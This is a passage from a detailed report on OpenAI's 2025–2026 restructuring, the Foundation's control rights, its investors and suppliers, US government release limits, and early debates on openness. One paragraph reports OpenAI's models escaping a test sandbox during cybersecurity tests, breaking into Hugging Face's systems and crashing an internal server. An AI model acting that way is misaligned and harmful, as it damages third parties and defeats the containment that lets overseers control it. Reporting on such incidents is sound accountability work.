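But $1 trillion may underestimate the caps. Microsoft's cap was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, so its target return of $92 billion would have grown to about $1.4 trillion by 2040, not counting other investors. If the caps had reached $5 trillion in total, the nonprofit would have been better off with ordinary shares unless OpenAI's value exceeded almost $7 trillion. So the longer OpenAI took to become extremely profitable, the less the old arrangement was worth to the nonprofit.

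Transformer reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. OpenAI says the Foundation's directors approved the terms unanimously, with help from independent financial advisers. Jennings hired her own adviser, the investment bank Moelis, and Bonta made his agreement conditional on the terms being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. These checks are reassuring, but the public cannot repeat them while the old caps and the warrant remain secret.

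Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for rapid growth when caution might be safer. The nonprofit had a similar incentive under the profit caps, because its right to profits above them was valuable only if OpenAI became enormously successful.

### How the Foundation controls the company

The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group comes from Class N shares, a special class that only the Foundation holds, and not from its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares give the Foundation's board the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and the right to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue more Class N shares. With limited exceptions, it needs the same approval to create other shares that can vote for directors.

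The Foundation's board may give up its Class N shares. It must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or to any significant weakening of the shares' rights. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but no automatic veto.

Other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but they can help to remove them. Under the company's certificate of incorporation, shareholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, but can dismiss no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation then chooses the replacement. If every ordinary share carries one vote, dismissing a director over the Foundation's opposition required about 90% of the other votes when the Foundation had a 26% stake. With a 22.3% stake, it requires about 86%, and if the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, it would require 67%.

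Jennings and Bonta secured almost identical commitments in exchange for not opposing the recapitalization. The most important are these:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
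- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- Within a year, a second Foundation director must also be off the company's board.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent, although the company's board decides who qualifies.
- OpenAI must give the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge.
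- The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.

Bonta told Fortune that he would "not be in court opposing OpenAI's recapitalization plan" and that the concessions would ensure OpenAI prioritized safety.

These terms are much stronger than the December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no special powers, but weaker than the 2019 rules, which put the mission first in every decision. When deciding on lobbying, for example, directors may now weigh the mission against profit. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI itself, but the Foundation no longer has that right beyond its powers over directors and safety.

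How much is left depends on what counts as "safety and security", which OpenAI has not publicly defined. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. The company also agreed to follow its 2018 charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI. Not For Private Gain calls this an important concession but notes that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the company more firmly.

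The attorneys general may supervise OpenAI more closely than before, even though the nonprofit they oversee has less control. They can enforce specific written promises, and senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. In 2023 the board had nobody outside OpenAI to turn to when the staff and Microsoft opposed it, but a future board could at least point to legal commitments that a public official is willing to enforce.

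### The same people on both boards

When the recapitalization closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman but not Kolter, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". In July 2026 the Foundation announced that David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial company BNY, were joining both boards. By September the Foundation had ten directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board.

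The overlap weakens the Class N shares as a safeguard. To decide whether the company's directors were neglecting the mission, nine of the ten members of the Foundation's board would have to judge their own conduct. They owe different duties in each role, and the attorneys general require them to take annual training on the difference. Even conscientious directors may find it hard to assess a plan impartially for the Foundation after approving it for the company.

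Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten directors as having commercial interests in OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, while Vélez and Vince lead companies that are OpenAI customers. Altman is the only OpenAI executive on the board, so OpenAI can reasonably say that most of the directors are independent in the narrow sense that they aren't its executives. But a customer's chief executive may not be independent enough to oppose OpenAI on a major decision.

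The OpenAI Foundation had until late October 2026 to have a second director who does not sit on the company's board. *Nyheder*, the Danish version of the Foundation's news page, lists the appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. The headline mentions only the Foundation's board, whereas the headline for Vélez and Vince mentions OpenAI's boards in the plural. This suggests that Christiano is the second director. If nobody else has joined or left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would also sit on the company's board.

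There is some evidence that the Foundation uses its powers. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. This is a real check on the company, but OpenAI loses much less from a delay than from cancelling a major model, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen in a serious conflict.

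In the summer of 2026, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

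OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but it has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain considers the company "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to put the mission first on safety. The group opposed the restructuring, and a serious mistake does not prove that directors were thinking about profit. The group's concern about resources is easier to support, because the committee consists of part-time directors and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. At the trial, Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization", although the committee that can block a release belongs to the Foundation.

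### The Foundation's $167 billion

The Foundation is extremely rich on paper. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a *New York Times* report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The rights are presumably the warrant, in which case the filing gives an estimate of the warrant's value but still not the number of shares it covers.

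The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or about one dollar for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. But it started the year with only $14 million and received the shares in late October, so it had little time to turn them into grants. It also can't spend the shares' value without selling them or borrowing against them.

*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the OpenAI Foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks, but gave no timetable. In March 2026 the Foundation hired its first full-time staff and said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, roughly half a percent of the value of its holdings. American law requires private foundations to distribute about 5% a year, which would be around $10 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but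 it is exempt because it is a public charity.

The Foundation's slow spending in its first year is understandable, since a new organisation can waste money by spending too fast, but it is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's own forecasts. Altman said in August 2026 that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, the Foundation will have spent very little of its money on preparing for AGI, which is its purpose, before AGI arrives.

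The founders wanted to spread the benefits of AGI, and the OpenAI Foundation could do a lot towards that with its $167 billion. But almost all of that wealth is in OpenAI shares, so the Foundation gets richer when OpenAI does well, including when OpenAI gains at its competitors' expense. The Foundation's wealth is therefore not evidence that power over AI has spread.

### Musk's attempt to undo the change

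Musk asked a court to reverse the restructuring. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit he had funded into a business. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. He wanted $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust and an end to the for-profit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board (OPB).

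OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It argued that Musk had known this and was suing because he had failed to get control of OpenAI and now owned a competitor, xAI. Both sides could cite the founders' emails and private notes from 2017. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, so the finding means that this period had begun by 2021 at the latest. By then OpenAI had announced the capped-profit company and its partnership with Microsoft. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

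OpenAI won the case, but neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, or whether Altman and Brockman had breached one. The verdict does not show that the restructuring was faithful to OpenAI's original purpose, and it does not support Musk's accusation that his former partners stole a charity.

Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date on which the time limit began was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. She said she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot".

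If the dismissal stands, the attorneys general are the main people who can still hold the nonprofit to its mission. They chose not to oppose the recapitalization on the condition that OpenAI kept its promises and had given them accurate information. Bonta's office confirmed in 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI. It disclosed this in response to a public records request from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 charities, labour groups and foundations.

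### Critics, OpenAI's defence and the planned share sale

Two leaders of that coalition, Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, took their case to investors in July, after OpenAI had filed initial papers for a public offering of shares on the stock market. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), they argued that buyers might not realise that a charity controls the company and must put its mission above the share price. The Class N shares are separate from the Foundation's 26% stake, so the Foundation could sell that whole stake and still choose the directors. Aguilar and Bracy asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI had fully disclosed these risks.

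Their warning partly conflicts with the view of other critics, who think the Foundation controls too little. An investor may dislike a board that can hold back a profitable model, but the attorneys general insisted on that power for the public's benefit. The disclosure the coalition demands would help both investors and the public, who need to know what "safety and security" covers and how directors with two roles will decide between the charity's interests and the shareholders'.

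Law professor Maroussia Lévesque (2026) doubts that such rules make much difference. Her report for the AI Now Institute, *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares OpenAI with Google, an ordinary corporation, and with Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a separate trust. She concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market", because advanced AI is so expensive that developers have to keep satisfying investors.

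OpenAI argues in its defence that money and the mission support each other. Taylor argued that a more successful company makes the Foundation richer, and that the new structure is "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". OpenAI can also cite the Safety and Security Committee's powers, which go well beyond those most companies give a charity.

The history of the profit caps fits Lévesque's view. OpenAI promised them when it was small and removed them when they made it harder to raise money. The history of nonprofit control is less clear. OpenAI's leaders also tried to end that control to raise money, but they backed down after the attorneys general became involved. Corporate rules restrained OpenAI in that case, but mainly because outside officials were able to defend them.

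A public offering would put more pressure on these rules by bringing in many shareholders who never agreed to a charity's mission and can sell as soon as they are disappointed. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's powers will continue after an offering. The Foundation's directors could stop the company from weakening the Class N shares, but most of them will also be directors of the company, which wants the offering to succeed.

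OpenAI has repeatedly delayed its public offering. In June 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September, Altman said the company would not rush, according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). On 1 December, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027.

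In the meantime, OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had aimed for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. If the new valuation includes the money raised, the sale would reduce the Foundation's share only slightly, to about 22%.

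## The suppliers, investors and government with leverage over OpenAI, 2025–2026

OpenAI raises large sums mainly to pay for computing power. Until January 2025 Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider. By late 2026 OpenAI also had large contracts with Amazon, Oracle and the chipmaker Nvidia, and it could sell its models on any company's cloud. But the same companies had also become its shareholders.

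### How Microsoft's exclusive rights ended

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the software and cloud company Oracle joined President Donald Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a $500 billion project to build AI data centres. Microsoft allowed this by giving up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity, GeekWire reported. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft also let OpenAI build more capacity of its own, mainly for research and training (Microsoft, 2025). The rest of the companies' contract still ran until 2030.

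That October, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent for the recapitalization. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* reports that the two companies reached a new contract in the process (Field, 2026). Microsoft lost its right of first refusal, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services and extended Microsoft's licence by two years, to 2032 (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft had reportedly never rejected a request from OpenAI, but its power to do so probably helped it get these terms.

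Under the October contract, Microsoft could also "now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". The word "now" implies that the earlier contract had restricted this. If so, the partnership had both tied Microsoft's computing power to OpenAI and discouraged one of the world's richest technology companies from developing AGI independently. Until OpenAI declared AGI, however, any AGI that Microsoft tried to build with OpenAI's intellectual property had to stay below a compute limit, which the companies said was much larger than the amount used to train leading models at the time.

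Six months later OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract again. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud.

| Term | Before October 2025 | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive, to 2030 | To 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
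| Sales on other clouds | OpenAI's API, the service through which developers use its models, only on Azure | API still only on Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers | All products on any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| Supply of computing | Exclusive to Microsoft until January 2025, then a right of first refusal on new capacity | No right of first refusal; OpenAI buys another $250 billion from Azure | Azure remains the "primary" cloud |
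| Revenue sharing | Each company pays the other | Continues until experts verify AGI | Only OpenAI pays, through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI's board, with a profit test added in 2023 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Nobody needs to |

OpenAI gained most of the commercial freedom in April, but Microsoft's payments from OpenAI became more certain because a declaration of AGI can no longer end them. Microsoft also no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI's revenue-share rate stays at 20%, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026).

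The companies did not publish the cap, but Reuters relayed a report in The Information that it is $38 billion in total. If the 20% applies to all of OpenAI's revenue, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion in revenue. With $300 billion in revenue over the period, it would pay Microsoft $38 billion instead of $60 billion. The cap therefore matters only if OpenAI grows very large, and investors in a public offering would be paying for that growth.

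### The AGI clause, 2019–2026

OpenAI originally excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence so that the nonprofit, rather than an investor, would decide how to use it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this idea through OpenAI's public statements. In July 2019 OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Its charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board would judge when the company had built one.

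This definition was too vague for a contract worth billions of dollars. A system might outperform accountants and programmers but not nurses or plumbers, and the charter does not say how to count jobs or who should run the comparison. Some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Futurism. They accepted it in 2019 because Microsoft was far behind in AI.

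The companies added a financial test for AGI in 2023. Willison recounts that The Information obtained documents describing it, which OpenAI had given to investors. Under the test, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits totaled about $100 billion, and Microsoft's target return of $92 billion would have made up most of that.

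A test based on capability could have cut Microsoft off from a powerful system before that system had made much money. Under the profit test, Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI could afford to pay it in full. The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold could have been many years away. The test was still open to dispute because it depended on what the systems could earn, not what they had earned.

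Press accounts disagree on how much Microsoft stood to lose if OpenAI reached AGI. Field writes that Microsoft would then have lost its rights to OpenAI's technology. But a source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. Futurism describes the profit test as a separate threshold, "sufficient AGI", which OpenAI could declare in addition to AGI in the ordinary sense. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because the contract is secret.

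In 2025 the AGI clause became a bargaining tool. OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Microsoft could have sued, but a court would have had to decide what AGI is. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with contracts in other industries that depend on uncertain events. In some biotech mergers, for example, the buyer pays more if regulators approve a drug by a certain date. Nobody can dispute whether they did, but AGI has no equivalent regulator.

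Under the October 2025 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies didn't say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how they defined AGI. Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they did not share a definition. A panel chosen by two companies with money at stake is also less independent than a regulator.

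Verification of AGI would have made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, stopped the revenue payments, and ended any remaining access Microsoft had to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Microsoft would have kept the models and products, including those built after AGI, until 2032.

The part about research could have been important because the companies defined research to include models intended only for internal use. Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal AGI by the end of 2026, and under the October contract, Microsoft might have lost access to it as soon as the panel verified that it was AGI. In the April announcement, OpenAI mentioned Microsoft's licence to "models and products" but did not mention research, so it is unclear whether Microsoft may use an AGI that OpenAI reserves for internal use.

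On 27 February 2026, the companies still said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later, they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Field both concluded that the AGI clause no longer had any effect. Field added that OpenAI may now never have to announce that it has reached AGI.

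Ending the clause had some benefits. OpenAI no longer has a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft has no reason to deny it. The clause might also have failed if OpenAI had tried to use it, since Microsoft would probably have gone to court. But the clause was the only known term in the contracts that limited an investor's access to AGI itself. If OpenAI sells an AGI before 2033, Microsoft will have a licence to it. The licence is non-exclusive, so other companies can have one too, which spreads access more widely, but OpenAI will choose which companies.

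### How Amazon's money loosened Microsoft's hold

The April changes resulted partly from a dispute over Amazon, the largest cloud provider and Microsoft's main competitor in that business. Amazon announced in February 2026 that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI and be the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run teams of AI agents.

OpenAI's API was still exclusive to Azure, so OpenAI and Amazon built their deal around a different kind of service. A stateless API answers each request without keeping anything for the next one. The "stateful" service they planned would store earlier work and stay connected to other tools, and it would run on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, customers who bought Frontier through Amazon would use Amazon's service, while those who bought it from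 OpenAI would use Azure.

Microsoft and OpenAI presented the Amazon deal as consistent with their contract. They said in a joint statement the same day that Azure would host any stateless requests from OpenAI's work with Amazon, and that Microsoft would receive a share of revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft therefore stood to earn money from sales by Amazon, its main competitor.

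*500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, by 张 for a Chinese business news site, summarises a *Financial Times* report that Microsoft had privately considered legal action. Microsoft did not sue, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The April contract removed the main reason for a dispute by letting OpenAI sell everything on any cloud.

Amazon paid $15 billion of its $50 billion investment at the start. The remaining $35 billion depended on conditions, and Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that one of them was an AGI milestone. GeekWire found in Amazon's filings that the company could be forced to pay the rest by a public offering of OpenAI's shares or by a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition Amazon had redacted. Amazon could also choose to pay sooner, and it stated in a filing that the commitment would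 end if it had not invested the money by 31 December 2028.

Neither event happened, but by the end of July 2026 Amazon had invested the full $50 billion and owned about 5% of OpenAI. 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* lists two further payments disclosed in Amazon's quarterly report, $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after it. People familiar with the deal told the *Financial Times* that Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after OpenAI had renegotiated its contract with Microsoft.

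This is good evidence that having two large suppliers made OpenAI less dependent on each. In 2019 Microsoft could insist on exclusivity because no other company was offering OpenAI a billion dollars. By 2026 Amazon was offering $50 billion, so OpenAI had much more to gain from escaping Microsoft's restrictions. Microsoft also had a large stake in OpenAI, so blocking Amazon's investment would have hurt its own.

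### How much OpenAI and Microsoft depend on each other

Microsoft is still a very important supplier to OpenAI. It recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2026). OpenAI also owed it $6 billion at the end of that year, about three months of payments at the year's average rate.

According to the report, Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of its $13 billion commitment by June 2026, so OpenAI brought it about twice as much revenue in a single year as it had invested in OpenAI since 2019. Much of that revenue pays for running data centres, so it isn't profit, but Hood was right in 2019 that selling computing to OpenAI could matter more than a capped return on the investment.

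*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI generated $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of the total. This was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox or from search and advertising. In the previous financial year, OpenAI provided 7% of Microsoft's revenue, and no customer provided more than 10%.

Microsoft's AI business is far more exposed. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, uses Microsoft's filings to estimate OpenAI's share at around 70%. That is plausible, although Microsoft may not count all of OpenAI's payments as AI revenue. In April 2026 Microsoft said that its AI business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026), and the $24.1 billion from OpenAI is 65% of that. Because the business was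 growing quickly, its actual revenue for the year was probably lower, which would make OpenAI's share higher.

OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. If $3 billion of the $10 billion Microsoft recorded in the September quarter was revenue share, the other $7 billion would still be more than half of that average. This comparison is rough, because OpenAI's spending was probably rising during the year. But it suggests that OpenAI was still buying much of its computing from Microsoft, and that its contracts had diversified faster than its actual supply.

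The $250 billion commitment will also tie OpenAI to Azure for years. At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would need more than six years to meet it, even if all of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI counted towards it. The companies did not publish a schedule or say what OpenAI would owe if it bought less.

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI can easily leave the other. Microsoft would lose a tenth of its revenue and most of its AI business if it cut off OpenAI, and would damage an investment worth around $200 billion. OpenAI would need to find somewhere else to run its products if it left.

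### Nvidia, SoftBank, Oracle and Stargate

OpenAI has made similar long-term commitments to other suppliers. It added $100 billion over eight years to its $38 billion contract with AWS, and agreed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI would buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, as part of Stargate. Together with the $250 billion for Azure, these contracts come to almost $690 billion.

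The Amazon deal is another example of the circular spending the FTC described. Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI, which promises to spend $138 billion on Amazon's cloud. OpenAI gets cash now and Amazon gets a customer for its chips. If OpenAI later prefers another company's chips, it will still owe Amazon for years of computing.

Nvidia invested on similar terms. It makes the GPUs that most AI developers use, including many that OpenAI rents through cloud companies. Nvidia and SoftBank each planned to invest $30 billion in three instalments. Briefly's *Amazon, Nvidia open their wallets to lock in OpenAI orders* reports that Nvidia's investment came with five gigawatts of capacity on its hardware, three for running models and two for training them.

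Nvidia had previously said it would invest up to $100 billion over time, which *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) estimates would have bought it as much as 15% of OpenAI. The smaller deal gave Nvidia less influence but left OpenAI to find the rest of the money elsewhere. By the summer, OpenAI was discussing up to $250 billion in "funding support" from Nvidia to help it lease a large data centre in Ohio, according to a CNBC report summarised by AskFuzz. If Nvidia backed such a lease, it would be OpenAI's financial guarantor as well as its supplier and shareholder.

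SoftBank's main contribution is money. Once it pays all its instalments, it will have invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 13%. It has less reason than a cloud company to favour a particular chip or data centre, but more to lose than most investors if OpenAI's value falls.

Siegler estimated in March 2026 that Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia would together own about 46% of OpenAI once they had paid everything they promised. Microsoft owned about 25% in June, more than the 23% he had estimated, probably because OpenAI had not yet issued all the new shares.

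These stakes don't let the four companies run OpenAI, because the Foundation appoints its directors and the four don't have enough votes to remove one. Their influence comes mainly from OpenAI's need for them to keep supplying computing or investing. None of them could stop OpenAI as easily as Microsoft could have in 2023, since OpenAI could move at least some work to the others. But most of them share an interest in OpenAI's growth, and having more suppliers doesn't protect OpenAI from that common pressure. If its directors delayed a major model for a year, revenue might fall while the bills from Azure, AWS and Oracle continued.

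### The same owners at Anthropic

Several of OpenAI's investors also own part of Anthropic. The figures below combine Siegler's estimates from March 2026 with later company filings. Anthropic has raised money in complicated ways, so its shareholders' percentages are uncertain.

| Company | Stake in OpenAI | Money in Anthropic | Estimated stake in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 25% | $5 billion | 1.3% |
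| Amazon | about 5% | $18 billion paid, up to $33 billion committed | 22% in May 2025, probably lower since |
| Nvidia | about 4% | $10 billion | 2.6% |
| Google | none known | not included in these estimates | about 13% |

Amazon and Google were Anthropic's largest shareholders. OpenAI's founders had wanted to stop Google from controlling AGI alone, but Google came to own a significant part of one of the strongest independent laboratories. Its stake let Google profit from Anthropic's success but did not give it control of the company.

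Shared ownership can weaken competition. If a business customer switches from OpenAI to Anthropic, Amazon loses a little on one investment and gains on the other. If both companies run their models on AWS, Amazon may earn cloud revenue either way. An investor with stakes in both has less reason to want either company to win customers by cutting prices. It might also learn about both companies' plans, or give scarce chips to whichever offered better terms.

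But the effect on competition between the laboratories is probably limited so far. Apart from Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic, the companies that invested in both hold fairly small stakes. OpenAI's managers are paid to make OpenAI succeed, and none of the four investors can replace them. The investors are also rivals. Microsoft wants AI developers to use Azure, Amazon wants them to use AWS, and Nvidia wants all of them to buy its chips. Each may gain from keeping several laboratories in business so that it doesn't depend on one customer.

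Microsoft has already benefited from investing in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In the quarter to June 2026, it gained $3.4 billion on OpenAI and $3.2 billion on its much smaller investment in Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* (2026). This is mixed evidence about the number of independent developers. Large technology companies are funding more than one frontier laboratory, so there are more developers than there would be if each company supported only its own, but those developers depend on an overlapping group of owners and suppliers.

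### What the competition authorities found

The FTC had warned about several of these problems in January 2025. Its staff found that the cloud companies investing in OpenAI and Anthropic had received rights to a share of the developers' revenue, and varying rights to be consulted, control some decisions or be an exclusive supplier.

The staff were concerned that the partnerships could make it harder for other AI developers to get computing power and skilled workers. They were also concerned that the partners' contracts, and software adapted to one company's systems, could make it more expensive for the partners to change cloud providers. Their third concern was that the cloud companies could learn sensitive technical and business information unavailable to their competitors.

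The FTC did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. OpenAI can now use and sell through several clouds, which reduces the concern about exclusivity. But its commitments to Azure and AWS make leaving either one more expensive, and Amazon and Microsoft have now each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the concern about sensitive information more serious.

In March 2025 the CMA found that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not count as a merger, because Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The CMA therefore could not investigate the partnership under merger law, and its decision did not establish whether the partnership was good or bad for competition.

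The changes since then support the CMA's view that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. If it had, it probably would not have let OpenAI sign a $138 billion contract with Microsoft's largest competitor. But under merger law, regulators assess one relationship at a time, so they may miss cases where several companies each have some influence over the same few developers.

### The US government

The US government can influence OpenAI in ways that no supplier can. Trump gave Stargate political support by announcing it at the White House, and the October 2025 contract made it easier for OpenAI to sell to national security agencies, whichever cloud they used. In 2026 the government also began to influence which models OpenAI could release.

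Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

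OpenAI agreed to a request, not an order, but it had reason to take the request seriously after what had happened to Anthropic. According to Lawfare, the system amounts to licensing in practice. In 2015 Altman wanted a government agency to monitor companies working on powerful AI, so a limit on releases does not necessarily contradict the founders' plan. Such a limit could stop any developer, including OpenAI, from using a dangerous lead. But if officials can decide case by case without published standards, they might favour one company over another, and power over AI would become more concentrated in the government.

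OpenAI's leaders have also tried to influence politics. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political fund. Brockman also helped finance Leading the Future, a fund started with Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. The fund supports candidates who favour national AI rules over stricter state laws.

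The donations were personal, and there is no public evidence that they led to better treatment for OpenAI. The government still asked the company to limit GPT-5.6. But the donations make it harder to trust that officials would treat every developer equally, especially when they make requests privately.

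## How much of its research and models OpenAI has shared, 2016–2026

In June 2026, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, then opened the model to everyone on 9 July. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the first American frontier model to go through a government access process. OpenAI could limit access because the model was available only through computers that it or its partners ran. If OpenAI had published the model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone could have downloaded them, and OpenAI could not have recalled those copies at the government's request.

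In 2015, OpenAI's founders promised to spread AI as widely as possible. Within a month, they had agreed among themselves that they could do this without sharing the technology itself.

### The dispute over openness, 2015–2016

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015) published *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay against its plan. He began with H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which a man could carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city. Alexander asked readers to imagine the elites of the 1910s and 1920s preparing for such a weapon. Sharing the design with everyone would stop any one government from monopolising it, but would also give it to whoever was most willing to use it.

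Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach made sense if AI improved gradually and stayed under its owners' control, because the main question would then be who owned it. He worried about a "hard takeoff", the kind of sudden acceleration Altman had described earlier that year, in which a system as smart as a cow in January is building a ring around the sun by February. If the design was public, a careless developer could skip the precautions that a careful one might spend months on, and finish first.

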